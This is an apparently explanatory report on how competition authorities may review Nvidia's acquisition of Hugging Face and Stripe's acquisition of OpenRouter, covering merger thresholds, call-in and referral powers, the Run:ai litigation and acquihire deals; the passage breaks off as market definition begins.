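# How competition authorities assess the purchase of AI model platforms by large technology firms

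## What AI model platforms do, and how merger review works

AI model platforms are online services through which software developers find, download, run and pay for artificial intelligence models. A model hub is a site where developers publish models and datasets for others to download, and the best known is Hugging Face. Other platforms sell hosted inference: they run a model on their own or rented machines and return its output for a fee. An API router, such as OpenRouter, gives customers access to many companies' models through one interface and one bill. (An API, or application programming interface, is the means by which one program calls another.)

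In 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for between $7 billion and a little over $8 billion, according to most press reports. Deals of this size can fall under merger control, the legal review of acquisitions for their effect on competition, which usually happens before a deal closes. The authorities that conduct these reviews, including the US Justice Department, the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission, can let a deal through, accept it with conditions, or try to stop it. On 6 December 2026 the Nvidia deal was still under review.

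### From a published model to a paid request

Training a language model produces files that hold its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. If a laboratory publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and adapt it. Developers call such a model open-weight, or loosely "open". OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access instead.

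The laboratory uploads its files to a hub, along with a licence and a page that describes the model. Hugging Face charges nothing to publish a public model. It pays for storage and bandwidth, which is not a trivial expense when one model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and earns money from company accounts, private storage and computing time. The laboratory could also use Alibaba's ModelScope, Google's Kaggle, or Nvidia's NGC, a catalogue of models and software tuned to Nvidia's chips. It can use several of these hubs at once, or put the files on its own website.

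Model platforms attract visitors that a private website lacks. In its announcement of the deal, Nvidia put the number of people who use Hugging Face at more than 18 million. By its count, the site holds over 3 million models, along with half a million datasets and a million applications. That is too many models to browse, so people type a query, filter by task, licence or size, and look at what is trending and what others have downloaded. The design of the search page and the lists therefore considerably influences which models people try. Searching is free. OpenRouter publishes rankings based on what its customers use, and Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented OpenRouter in the sale, calls them a key source of industry data.

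A developer who has picked the model rarely downloads it by hand. Hugging Face maintains a free software library called Transformers, and a single line of code with the model's name makes the library download the files from Hugging Face's servers and load them. Several other popular programs for running models download from the same servers by default. Developers can easily change this setting, but most people leave defaults alone. Neither the laboratory nor the hub earns money from the download. The developer pays only for the machine, which may be a laptop for a small model or a rack of data-centre chips for a very large one. Libraries of this kind also depend on code for each make of chip. A model that runs fast on Nvidia's hardware may run slowly on a rival's, or not at all, until somebody writes and tunes that code.

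Many companies buy hosted inference instead of running a model themselves. They pay the host by the hour for a dedicated machine or by the token, a fragment of text that in English averages about three-quarters of a word. The host buys chips or rents them from a cloud firm. Hugging Face also sells hosting, and its customers can choose chips from Nvidia or some other makers. When they choose Nvidia's, part of their payment already goes to Nvidia through the host and the cloud firm that bought the hardware. The laboratory that made the model gets nothing unless its licence or a contract with the host gives it a share.

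Customers have many other hosts to choose from. Together AI and Fireworks AI specialise in running open models. The large cloud firms list open models next to closed ones in their catalogues (Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry, Google's Model Garden) and add the charge to the customer's existing bill. Because the weights are public, a company that dislikes every host's terms can rent chips and run the model itself.

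The last step is the router. Several hosts may offer our laboratory's model at different prices and speeds, and a customer who always wanted the best of them would need an account with each. With OpenRouter, the customer's program sends one request, which either names a model or lets the router choose. OpenRouter selects a host, forwards the request and returns the answer. If the host is down, it tries another. According to Orrick, this lets customers switch models without rewriting code or renegotiating contracts.

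OpenRouter makes money by adding a percentage fee to the underlying model's cost, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026). At a 5 percent fee, for example, $1,000 of model use would cost the customer $1,050. OpenRouter would keep $50, but its rules for choosing a host would determine who receives the $1,000. Hosts and laboratories therefore care about its neutrality, even though its own cut is small.

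Unlike hubs, routers also carry closed models. Hubs do not distribute OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models because the weights are not available to download, but OpenRouter sells access to them alongside open models. Customers can bypass a router by contracting directly with a laboratory, using a cloud firm's catalogue, or running free gateway software such as LiteLLM on their own servers. Commercial rivals include Ramp, an expense-management software company that launched Router.com on 19 August 2026, the day Stripe announced its purchase of OpenRouter (Forrester, *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer*, 2026). Hugging Face also has a feature that passes requests to outside hosts, so the categories of hub and router overlap.

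### The two deals

Nvidia and Hugging Face signed their agreement on 2 September 2026, and Nvidia announced it the next day. The price is $12,930,300,000, probably chosen as a joke, since its leading digits match the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji, 129303. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that about $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1.0 billion to an equity programme to retain employees who move to Nvidia. No single chipmaker has owned the hub before. Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors, because AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all took part in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

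For that price Nvidia gets a company with roughly $150 million of annualised revenue (current sales projected over a year). Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision*, puts the price at about 86 times revenue and concludes that Nvidia values Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI more than its current business. Without the retention money, the multiple is nearer 79. The conclusion is plausible, but the multiple alone is not enough to support it, because investors also pay high prices for fast growth and had already valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023. A competition authority can investigate the motive more directly by demanding the papers in which Nvidia's managers justified the purchase to their board. These usually show what the buyer expects to gain and from whom.

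Nvidia expects to close its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to a securities filing that Estrada cites. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that the three founders intend to stay and that one of them, Clem Delangue, said the aim was to keep running a neutral platform inside Nvidia. Nvidia has pledged that developers will not need its chips to use the site.

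Stripe did not disclose the price when it announced its agreement to buy OpenRouter on 19 August 2026. The New York Times reported $7.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for the founders and $6 billion for investors, while Axios reported more than $8 billion, mostly in stock (Dina, 2026, *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more*). A few days earlier, Bloomberg's sources had said more than $7 billion, and before that the Wall Street Journal had reported talks at about $10 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*). The figures may differ partly because Stripe is a private company with no daily share price, so people can value the same amount of its stock differently. Each figure is at least five times the $1.3 billion at which investors had valued OpenRouter earlier in the year.

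OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers. OpenRouter (2026) described the company as a 90-person startup and reported that it handles more than 10 trillion tokens a day. It also reported over 10 million developers and companies as users, up from the 8 million developers it had claimed in May. These are the company's own counts, and someone who tried the service once may count as one user, just like a firm that spends thousands of dollars a day. The token figure is more informative than the user figure because customers pay for tokens.

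Stripe announced on 10 November 2026 that it had completed its purchase of OpenRouter, according to Stripe Japan's press release *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026). OpenRouter had said in August that it expected closing to take weeks. An authority with doubts about Nvidia's deal can still act before the companies combine, but one with doubts about Stripe's would have to change or undo a finished purchase. Nvidia also has ties to OpenRouter. Dina reports that it was one of OpenRouter's backers, and Stripe's announcement lists it among OpenRouter's customers.

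### The legal tests and the phases of review

In merger review, officials compare the competition they expect if the deal goes ahead with the competition they expect if it does not. The law sets how large and how likely a loss of competition must be to justify stepping in. Neither the buyer's size nor a high purchase price is in itself a ground for prohibition.

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits an acquisition if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The Supreme Court held in *Brown Shoe* (1962) that Congress had chosen the words "may be" because its concern was with probabilities. The government therefore need not show that harm is certain, but it must show more than a bare possibility. Courts have never settled on a percentage for the required probability.

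The European Union's Merger Regulation of 2004 requires the European Commission to prohibit a deal that would "significantly impede effective competition", in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. Under the previous regulation, the Commission had to find dominance to prohibit any deal. The drafters of the new one removed that requirement so that the Commission could also prohibit deals that would hurt customers without producing a dominant firm.

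Under both laws, authorities consider quality, choice and the pace of innovation as well as price. Factors other than price matter for a model hub like Hugging Face because most of what it provides is free. A loss of competition there might mean poorer search results or slower support for some makers' chips, with no change in price.

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires firms planning a sufficiently large deal to notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, normally for 30 days. The two agencies agree on which of them will review the deal. Most deals close after this waiting period without a public decision. If officials still have serious questions, they issue a "second request" for documents and data, which can take the firms months to satisfy, and the firms may not close until 30 days after both have complied. Firms sometimes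 withdraw their filing and resubmit it, which gives officials another 30 days without a second request. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell how far a review has progressed from the time elapsed. In the Nvidia case, the Justice Department was asking questions by late October 2026 but had made no second request public, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, a Taiwanese news report.

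The European Union sets tighter formal deadlines. The Commission has 25 working days from a complete notification for its initial review, or 35 if the firms offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case. If it has "serious doubts", it opens an in-depth investigation of 90 working days, which can be extended to 125. It can pause the deadlines when firms fail to supply information. Firms also talk to officials before they notify, often for months, so a large case can last more than a year even though the formal phases add up to much less.

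The American and European systems differ most in who has to persuade a court. An American agency must convince a federal judge to block a contested merger. The courts follow a sequence that the federal appeals court in Washington set out in *Baker Hughes* (1990). The government first presents evidence that the deal will probably harm competition. The firms then try to rebut it, for instance by showing that new competitors could enter easily. If they succeed, the government must present more evidence, and it bears the burden of persuasion throughout. The European Commission decides for itself whether to allow a merger, and firms that disagree must challenge the decision afterwards in the EU's General Court. The Commission still carries the burden of proof, and in *CK Telecoms* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice set the standard at more likely than not. In both systems, firms that defend a deal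 by its benefits have to prove those benefits.

### Horizontal, vertical and conglomerate mergers

How an authority makes its forecast depends on the relationship between the two businesses. In a horizontal merger, the firms are rivals. If OpenRouter bought Ramp's Router.com, customers would immediately lose the option of playing one off against the other, even if the merged firm didn't change its strategy. The merged firm could also raise its fee, because some of the customers who left would switch to its own subsidiary.

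A vertical merger joins firms at different stages of the same supply chain. Nvidia's chips are an input to hosted inference, which Hugging Face sells, so this part of the deal is vertical. The number of competitors at each stage stays the same. The usual worry is foreclosure, which means the merged firm could shut rivals out of supplies or customers, or make their access worse. For example, a chipmaker that owned a host might supply rival hosts last when chips are scarce.

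A conglomerate merger combines products that customers may use together but that are neither rivals nor stages of one supply chain. Stripe and OpenRouter fit this description fairly well. A company that builds an AI product uses Stripe to collect money from its customers and a router to spend money on models. Forrester says that OpenRouter determines where a customer's AI spending goes, while Metronome, Stripe's usage-billing business, turns the customer's own AI sales into bills. The concern is that the owner will use a strong position in one product to push the other, by bundling them or making them work badly with competitors' versions.

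The Nvidia deal does not fit neatly into one category. Hugging Face's paid hosting business is small compared with its free hub, and the hub does not need Nvidia's chips to store and distribute files. However, the hub influences which models developers choose and which software they use to run them, and these choices often affect which hardware they use. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says the thing to watch is whether Nvidia will steer developers toward its own products. That is closer to a conglomerate concern than a vertical one, and an authority that looked only at the supply of chips to Hugging Face's hosting business would miss it.

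Neither buyer ran a comparable platform of the same size, so most of the concerns are not about direct rivals combining. The businesses do overlap slightly. Nvidia has its NGC catalogue, though it also publishes more than 500 open models on Hugging Face and calls itself the site's largest contributor. Stripe said in its announcement that it had been helping companies "route tokens efficiently" since the previous year, which sounds like a small or early version of OpenRouter's business. An authority would want to know how far Stripe planned to expand this work.

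Authorities find it harder to challenge a merger when the firms have no large direct overlap. When two big rivals merge, American courts presume harm from their combined market share, and the firms must rebut it. In the 2019 case over AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, the appeals court in Washington confirmed that the government cannot rely on that presumption against a vertical merger, because such a deal does not change market shares. The government had to prove its case from facts about the particular companies, and it lost.

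## Establishing whether an authority may review the deal

An authority has jurisdiction to review a merger only if the deal meets conditions set by law. Most merger laws base those conditions on turnover, a company's sales in its last financial year. Companies already report their turnover and auditors check it, so lawyers can usually tell quickly whether the companies must notify the authority of a deal. Turnover is also a fair guide to a company's importance as a competitor in most industries, such as cement, where a company with hardly any sales puts little pressure on its rivals.

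Turnover is a poor guide to a model hub's importance. Hugging Face has 18 million users but brings in only about $150 million a year. Young software companies often put off charging until they have built an audience, so a large firm can buy them before their sales reach any threshold for review. The European Competition Network (2026), which brings together the European Commission and the national competition authorities, acknowledged in a statement that thresholds based only on turnover may miss harmful deals.

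Legislators have tried two ways to bring deals below the ordinary thresholds under review. Germany and Austria added tests based on the price of the deal, on the theory that a company bought for hundreds of millions of euros must be important. Other countries gave their authority a call-in power, which lets it demand notification of a deal below the thresholds. A price test is easier to predict, but it can catch deals with little connection to the country, so it also needs a condition about local activity. A call-in power can reach almost any deal, so firms can't be sure in advance whether an authority will use it.

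### Hugging Face under the main thresholds

The table gives the main tests as of early December 2026. Nvidia is large enough that it meets, or very probably meets, every condition on the buyer's side, so whether a test is met depends mostly on Hugging Face.

| Test | Conditions | Does the Nvidia deal meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Deal worth more than $535.5 million; or more than $133.9 million, if one firm has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million | Yes |
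| EU, main test | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion; EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two firms | No |
| EU, alternative test | Combined worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion; EU turnover above €100 million for each of at least two firms; and, in each of at least three member states, combined turnover above €100 million, with at least two firms above €25 million each | Almost certainly not |
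| Germany, turnover | Combined worldwide turnover above €500 million; German turnover above €50 million for one firm and €17.5 million for another | Possibly |
| Germany, deal value | Combined worldwide turnover above €500 million; one firm above €50 million in Germany; price above €400 million; target has substantial operations in Germany | Probably, if the turnover test fails |
| Austria, deal value | Combined turnover above €300 million worldwide and €15 million in Austria; price above €200 million; target significantly active in Austria | Probably |
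| UK, turnover | Target's UK turnover above £100 million | Almost certainly not |
| UK, share of supply | Deal creates or increases a share of at least 25 percent of some category of goods or services; one firm has UK turnover above £10 million | Possibly |
| UK, hybrid | One firm has at least 33 percent of some category and UK turnover above £350 million; the other has a link to the UK | Probably |
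| France | Combined worldwide turnover above €250 million; French turnover above €80 million for each of at least two firms | Almost certainly not |

Nvidia's deal and Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter are both far above the upper American filing threshold, beyond which the size of the firms no longer matters. The Federal Trade Commission adjusts its thresholds every year, and Hinckley Allen's *Revised Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026*, a law firm's summary, gives those that took effect on 17 February. The price of the Nvidia deal is about 24 times the upper one. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*, the thresholds in force when a deal closes apply, so next year's will probably govern the Nvidia deal, but no annual adjustment could be large enough to exempt it. At the reported prices, both deals fall in the highest fee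 band, which costs $2.46 million per filing.

In the United States, the thresholds determine only which parties must notify the agencies of a deal and wait before closing it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to acquisitions of any size, and the agencies can sue over a deal that nobody had to report, even after it closes. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission normally cannot use its merger powers to review a deal that falls below the thresholds.

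Hugging Face's worldwide revenue of $150 million is about €129 million, which would fall short of the €250 million in the EU's main test even if every customer were European. Under the alternative test, more than 77 percent of its revenue would have to come from the EU to pass €100 million, and three member states would each have to contribute more than €25 million. The company doesn't publish sales by country, but that concentration would be highly unusual for a New York company with customers all over the world. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, also concludes that the European Commission would not normally review the purchase.

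The $150 million reported in the press is annualised revenue, which is a projection, whereas the Commission normally uses the latest audited accounts. For an agreement signed in September 2026, those would usually be the accounts for 2025. If Hugging Face has been growing, the turnover the Commission would use is lower than $150 million, which puts the deal even further below the EU thresholds.

For an API router, officials would first have to decide what counts as turnover. If OpenRouter arranges a sale between its customer and a host, its turnover under the Commission's guidance is only its fee. If it buys the model's output and resells it, the customer's whole payment counts. In the earlier example of a 5 percent fee, $1,000 of model use would mean turnover of $50 in the first case and $1,050 in the second. Officials would have to read OpenRouter's contracts to see who sets the price and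 who bears the loss if the customer doesn't pay.

Germany's ordinary turnover test is much easier to meet than the EU's. Hugging Face would need €17.5 million from German customers, a little under 14 percent of its revenue. If it earns less, the deal would fall under the deal-value test. The price of roughly €11 billion is more than 25 times the German limit, but Hugging Face must also have substantial operations in Germany. Joint guidance from the German and Austrian authorities explains that they can measure this by users as well as sales, especially where a service is free. Germany has many software developers, so a hub with 18 million users is almost certainly important there. But the test's boundary is uncertain, and according to A&O Shearman's *Driving uncertainty*, even a ruling by Germany's supreme court did not clarify when the test applies.

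Austria's value test is similar to Germany's, with a lower price threshold. A purchase of Hugging Face might qualify for review without it, since Austria's ordinary turnover test can cover a target with little more than €1 million of Austrian sales if the buyer supplies the rest. In both countries, a deal that meets a threshold needs clearance before it closes, even if officials have no concerns about it. A compulsory European filing is therefore most likely in Germany or Austria, rather than at the EU level.

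Notification is voluntary in the United Kingdom, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a case on its own initiative and order the firms to keep their businesses separate. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about £110 million, so it would meet the turnover test only if nearly all of that came from British customers. The deal is more likely to meet the other tests. For the share-of-supply test, the CMA can choose any reasonable category of goods or services, which need not match an economic market. Nvidia's NGC catalogue adds a little to Hugging Face's share of model downloads, and the law does not require a large increase. The hybrid test, in force since January 2025, requires no overlap between the firms' businesses, because Parliament designed it for powerful firms that buy small ones in a different business. Nvidia's estimated 90 percent share of AI chips is far above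 the required third, and Hugging Face's British users give it the necessary link to the United Kingdom.

The CMA may still leave the case to foreign authorities. It has said it will sometimes wait when they are reviewing a worldwide deal and their remedies would protect British customers too. It normally has four months to act on a completed deal, which would give it until about 10 March 2027 for Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter.

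### Call-in powers in France, Italy and other member states

France has clear reasons to take an interest in the deal, since Hugging Face's founders are French and the French authority has been investigating Nvidia's conduct for years, but French merger control now covers fewer deals. According to the law firm Willkie, Parliament raised the general revenue thresholds in April 2026, from €150 million to €250 million worldwide and from €50 million to €80 million in France. The new thresholds took effect on 1 September, the day before Nvidia signed. Even to meet the old French threshold, Hugging Face would have needed to earn almost 40 percent of its revenue in France.

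France's Autorité de la concurrence estimates that the change removes 20 to 30 percent of notifications. In *Adoption of the Economic Life Simplification Bill*, it welcomed the reform partly because it frees staff for the more problematic mergers. It also said that it was still working on a targeted call-in power, which it does not yet have. According to the European Competition Network's list of June 2026, nine EU countries have a call-in power: Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Twelve others, including France, are considering one.

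Italy uses its power the most. A 2022 law lets its competition authority demand a notification if three conditions hold, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition* explains. No more than six months may have passed since the deal closed. The firms must meet one of two Italian turnover tests or have worldwide turnover above €5 billion. And the authority must identify a concrete risk to competition in Italy, considering the effect on small innovative companies. Under the authority's guidelines, such a risk can exist even when the target earns nothing in Italy, for instance because Italians use its service for free.

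Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face fits the guidelines closely. Nvidia's turnover alone exceeds €5 billion, Italian developers use the hub for free, and the deal has not closed. The only real obstacle is that the authority must find a concrete risk, which would require evidence about how Nvidia might use the platform. Stripe's deal could also qualify, because Italy's six-month limit does not expire until 10 May 2027 and the two firms' combined worldwide turnover very likely exceeds €5 billion.

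Authorities outside Italy have rarely used these powers. An Irish competition official, quoted by the regulatory news service MLex, said in June 2026 that nearly every other authority had called in only one merger. Denmark called in two on successive days in August 2025, including Uber's completed purchase of the owner of the taxi company Dantaxi. Italy had called in ten since 2023, by A&O Shearman's count; two ended in remedies and one was abandoned. Such low use weakens the complaint that call-ins leave every small deal in doubt, though the figures don't include deals that buyers dropped because they feared a call-in.

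### Referral to Brussels and the dispute over Run:ai

Under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, a member state can ask the European Commission to review a deal that is too small for the EU thresholds, if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to harm competition significantly in the state that asks. The state must make the request within 15 working days of the deal's notification or, if no notification is required, of the day its authority learns of the deal. Other member states may join the request. If the Commission accepts and the deal has not closed, the firms must wait for its decision before closing.

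The original merger regulation included this referral route mainly for countries without a merger law of their own. For a long time the Commission discouraged countries that had such a law from using the route for deals that did not meet their national thresholds. In 2021 it began inviting these referrals, with small technology and pharmaceutical targets in mind.

The policy failed in court over its first case. Illumina, the leading maker of DNA sequencing machines, had agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for early signs of cancer. Grail had no European sales, so the deal met no threshold anywhere in the EU. France asked the Commission to review it, five other countries joined the request, and the Commission prohibited the deal in September 2022. On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have accepted the request. According to Chambers'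 *Merger Control 2026*, the judgment means that the Commission cannot accept a deal from a member state if the deal falls below both the EU's thresholds and that state's own.

The judges reasoned partly from the purpose of the system. Merging firms must be able to identify "easily and quickly" which authority they have to approach, according to a passage that the law firm Weil quotes in *Catch Me If You Can*. Open-ended referrals to the European Commission would prevent this. The court left it to EU and national legislators to amend the rules if the thresholds let harmful mergers through, HWH notes in a legal bulletin.

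Several national legislators had already created call-in powers, but the judgment did not expressly address whether those would support a referral. The test case was Nvidia's 2024 agreement to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides computing work among AI chips so that fewer of them stand idle. Run:ai had negligible revenues, according to a Commission statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), and the deal met neither the EU nor the Italian notification thresholds. The Italian authority called the deal in, Nvidia notified it there, and the authority then asked the Commission to take over. The Commission agreed on 31 October 2024, as ANSA's *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* reported that day, and cleared the deal without conditions in December.

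Nvidia sued anyway, on 10 January 2025. It was already free to buy Run:ai, so its interest is presumably in later acquisitions. The notice of the case in the EU's Official Journal, *Case T-15/25* (2025), sets out two arguments. Nvidia argues first that Italy's power is loosely defined, discretionary and exercised after the fact, so a referral based on it creates the same uncertainty that the court condemned in Illumina. It also argues that Italy sent the request too late.

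The obvious answer to the first argument is that Illumina concerned countries with no jurisdiction, whereas Italy had jurisdiction under a law its parliament had passed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* argues that a call-in power satisfies the rule that the referring country must have jurisdiction, but arguably not the court's concern about certainty, because firms can't quickly tell whether an authority will use it. Both readings are reasonable. Italy's law offers some predictability, since a company the size of Nvidia knows that it will always meet the €5 billion condition and that the authority can't call in a deal more than six months after closing. It is much harder to predict whether the authority will find a concrete risk.

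Nine countries, including Italy, France and the Netherlands, received permission to support the Commission in court, and the American technology lobby Chamber of Progress supports Nvidia, according to *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025). The General Court, the EU's lower court, heard the case over two days in March 2026. Its judgment is due on 16 December, according to an MLex report that Bologa links to.

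If the Commission wins, any of the nine countries with call-in powers could reliably refer deals to it. Italy could then call in the Hugging Face deal and refer it, and the Commission could investigate the effects in every country that joined the request. Buyers of small technology companies would have to plan for a possible Commission review even when no threshold required a filing. The Commission seems to have been waiting for the outcome of the case. Weil reports in *Catch Me If You Can Part II* that, by spring 2026, it had accepted no below-threshold referral based on a call-in since Run:ai.

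If Nvidia wins on its first argument, call-in cases will stay with the countries that open them. National authorities could still review small deals under their own laws, as Italy could with Hugging Face, and several might examine the same deal at once, each with its own timetable. Weil expects that another defeat for the Commission would strengthen calls to amend the Merger Regulation, either by lowering its thresholds or by expressly permitting referrals of call-in cases. A win on the second argument alone would matter less, because the Commission could still accept these referrals, though national authorities would have to request them sooner. Either way, the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, so December's judgment may not settle the law.

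The dispute over call-ins may not determine whether the Commission can review the Hugging Face deal. If the deal meets Germany's or Austria's ordinary or deal-value threshold, that country has jurisdiction under a fixed rule, not at an official's discretion. It could then refer the deal to the Commission under Illumina, however the court rules on call-ins. The firms can also request a single Commission review if at least three member states have jurisdiction, and they may prefer that to several national reviews.

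A deal can also reach the Commission through Luxembourg, the last member state without a merger law. Article 22 was written to let such states refer deals, and the General Court confirmed in July 2025 that the Commission may accept Luxembourg's referrals. In principle, Luxembourg could refer almost any deal that threatens competition there. Weil reports that it has shown no wish to refer deals without a clear local connection and that it plans to adopt a merger law, which would close this route.

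A deal can still be referred to the Commission for some time after it closes. In 2026 the Commission refused a Portuguese request to examine the airport-equipment company Vanderlande's purchase of Siemens Logistics because the firms had completed it more than a year earlier. This fits the Commission's older guidance, now withdrawn, that it would generally decline a referral made more than six months after a publicly known closing. By that standard, a country with jurisdiction could still refer Stripe's deal until May 2027.

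Authorities without merger jurisdiction have one more option, the law against abuse of a dominant position. In *Towercast* (2023), a case about French television transmission, the Court of Justice held that a national authority may use that law against a completed merger that escaped review. The French authority imposed the first fine on this basis in November 2025, on the medical booking company Doctolib for buying a rival, Mon Docteur, in 2018. The fine was only €50,000 because the law had been unclear at the time of the purchase. This option best suits the purchase of a direct rival, because the authority must show that the purchase substantially impeded competition in the market the buyer dominates. It suits Nvidia and Hugging Face less well, because Nvidia is dominant in chips, which Hugging Face doesn't make.

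No European authority had publicly opened a merger review of the Hugging Face deal by 6 December 2026. That is weak evidence that nothing is happening, because the talks that precede a notification are confidential. Bologa writes that European regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's pledge of neutrality, but she doesn't name an authority or describe a formal step, and officials can ask about a pledge without having jurisdiction over the deal. Ten civil society organisations have urged European competition authorities in writing to investigate, arguing that Europe could replace its dependence on foreign models with dependence on one company's chips. On 4 December Nvidia was still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

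### Deals built as licences, hirings and minority stakes

Jurisdiction also depends on whether the deal counts as a merger. Since 2024 large technology firms have repeatedly paid a startup for a licence to its technology and hired its founders and best engineers, without buying the company. The startup's investors receive much of the licence fee, and the company continues with its remaining staff. People in the industry call this a reverse acquihire. It can give the technology firm most of what it would get from an acquisition, in a few weeks and often without a merger filing.

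Nvidia made the largest such deal in December 2025, with Groq, a startup that designed chips for running AI models. It paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's chief executive, president and other staff. By 16 March 2026 it had announced a processor that used Groq's technology. A week later, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), she and Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned Nvidia about the deal, which they described as an acquisition in all but name. They cited reports that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some of its work and that talks ended after Nvidia's deal.

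In September 2026 the press reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had arranged the Groq deal to avoid merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department is also asking questions about Hugging Face and has been investigating Nvidia's business practices since President Biden's term, so officials probably know the company well by now.

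American notification rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets. Employees aren't assets that one company can sell to another. The Federal Trade Commission's staff generally treat an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, because the seller gives up the right to use or sell the technology, but a non-exclusive licence leaves the seller free to license it again. Judged by its form, a deal that combines a non-exclusive licence with job offers therefore doesn't have to be reported, even if the company pays $20 billion.

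A federal regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, requires officials to disregard any device firms use to avoid notification and to judge the substance of the transaction. The government would have to prove that purpose, for instance with emails showing that executives chose a licence because an acquisition would take too long to clear. A wish for speed might not be enough, since speed is an ordinary commercial aim, but a plan to escape review would be. Even if the firms did not breach the notification rules, the agencies could argue that the buyer acquired assets and that the deal violates section 7 because of its effects.

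A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to the heads of both agencies lists Nvidia's deal with Groq alongside Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept, and Google's with Character.AI and later with Windsurf. Officials have inquired into several of these deals. On 16 January 2026, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency would look into acquihires by large technology firms as a group. A broader inquiry could show how often these deals replace acquisitions that would have required a filing, which is hard to judge case by case.

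The British and German competition authorities have both found that hiring a company's staff can amount to a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection, a chatbot developer, about $650 million, mostly for access to its models, and hired most of its staff. That September Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this was a merger under British law because the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business that had passed to Microsoft. The CMA had jurisdiction under the share-of-supply test, but it cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. In November 2024 the German authority said that hiring staff can be a merger if it transfers the core of a company, but it could not review the deal because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

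The European Commission never ruled on the effects of the Inflection deal. Seven national authorities had asked it to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment removed the basis for them, as Weil recounts. The Commission still maintained that the arrangement was a merger. Authorities in Europe could thus easily treat a hiring as a merger but had much more difficulty showing that it met a threshold for review.

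The companies deny that such deals are mergers. Microsoft said in 2024 that hiring talented people promotes competition and should not count as a merger. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told employees that the company was not buying Groq. Groq continued to operate its cloud service under a new chief executive and can license its designs to others. The companies can also argue that engineers have every right to change jobs, and that treating group hiring as a merger would let a startup's owners and regulators prevent them from doing so. A startup that is running out of money may have no better offer, and investors will fund fewer risky companies if every exit needs a long review.

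The argument about workers' freedom is strong for ordinary recruitment but much weaker when a contract with the employer moves the leadership and many of the engineers together and pays the owners as if they had sold the company. The right to license Groq's designs again is also less valuable if the people who could improve them now work for Nvidia. Still, the companies are right that the remaining business sometimes survives as a competitor. Another startup, Cognition, took over Windsurf's product days after Google hired Windsurf's leaders. An authority can check this by asking what the startup sells a year later, who has taken a licence, and whether customers still see it as a serious alternative.

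EU merger control covers the purchase of a minority stake only if it gives the buyer control, meaning decisive influence over the company's strategy. British law also covers "material influence", which a shareholding well below half can give. In the United States, buying voting shares above the threshold can require a filing even without control, but buying non-voting shares does not, so Meta could take a 49 percent non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI without filing. A large supplier can therefore become important to a company in stages without any single stage being reviewable in Europe. Nvidia already backs Reflection AI, a developer of open models, and Stan reports that the two are discussing either a takeover or a larger investment. Which they choose could determine which authorities may review the deal.

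A licence would have been a poor substitute for buying Hugging Face. Nvidia, like anyone else, can already copy the company's Transformers library for free, and it could have tried to hire the founders. Neither step would have given it the site, the user accounts or the servers from which other companies' software downloads models by default. A buyer that wants those has to take over the business, which makes a platform deal harder to keep out of merger control than the purchase of a research team.

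## Defining the market for model hosting

Once an authority has jurisdiction over the Nvidia deal, it must decide which services compete with Hugging Face before it can interpret the company's market share. Hugging Face is probably the largest site that publishes AI models for download, by a wide margin, but it is tiny among all the companies that give developers access to AI models. Its revenue is $150 million, a very small fraction of the sales of OpenAI or Amazon.

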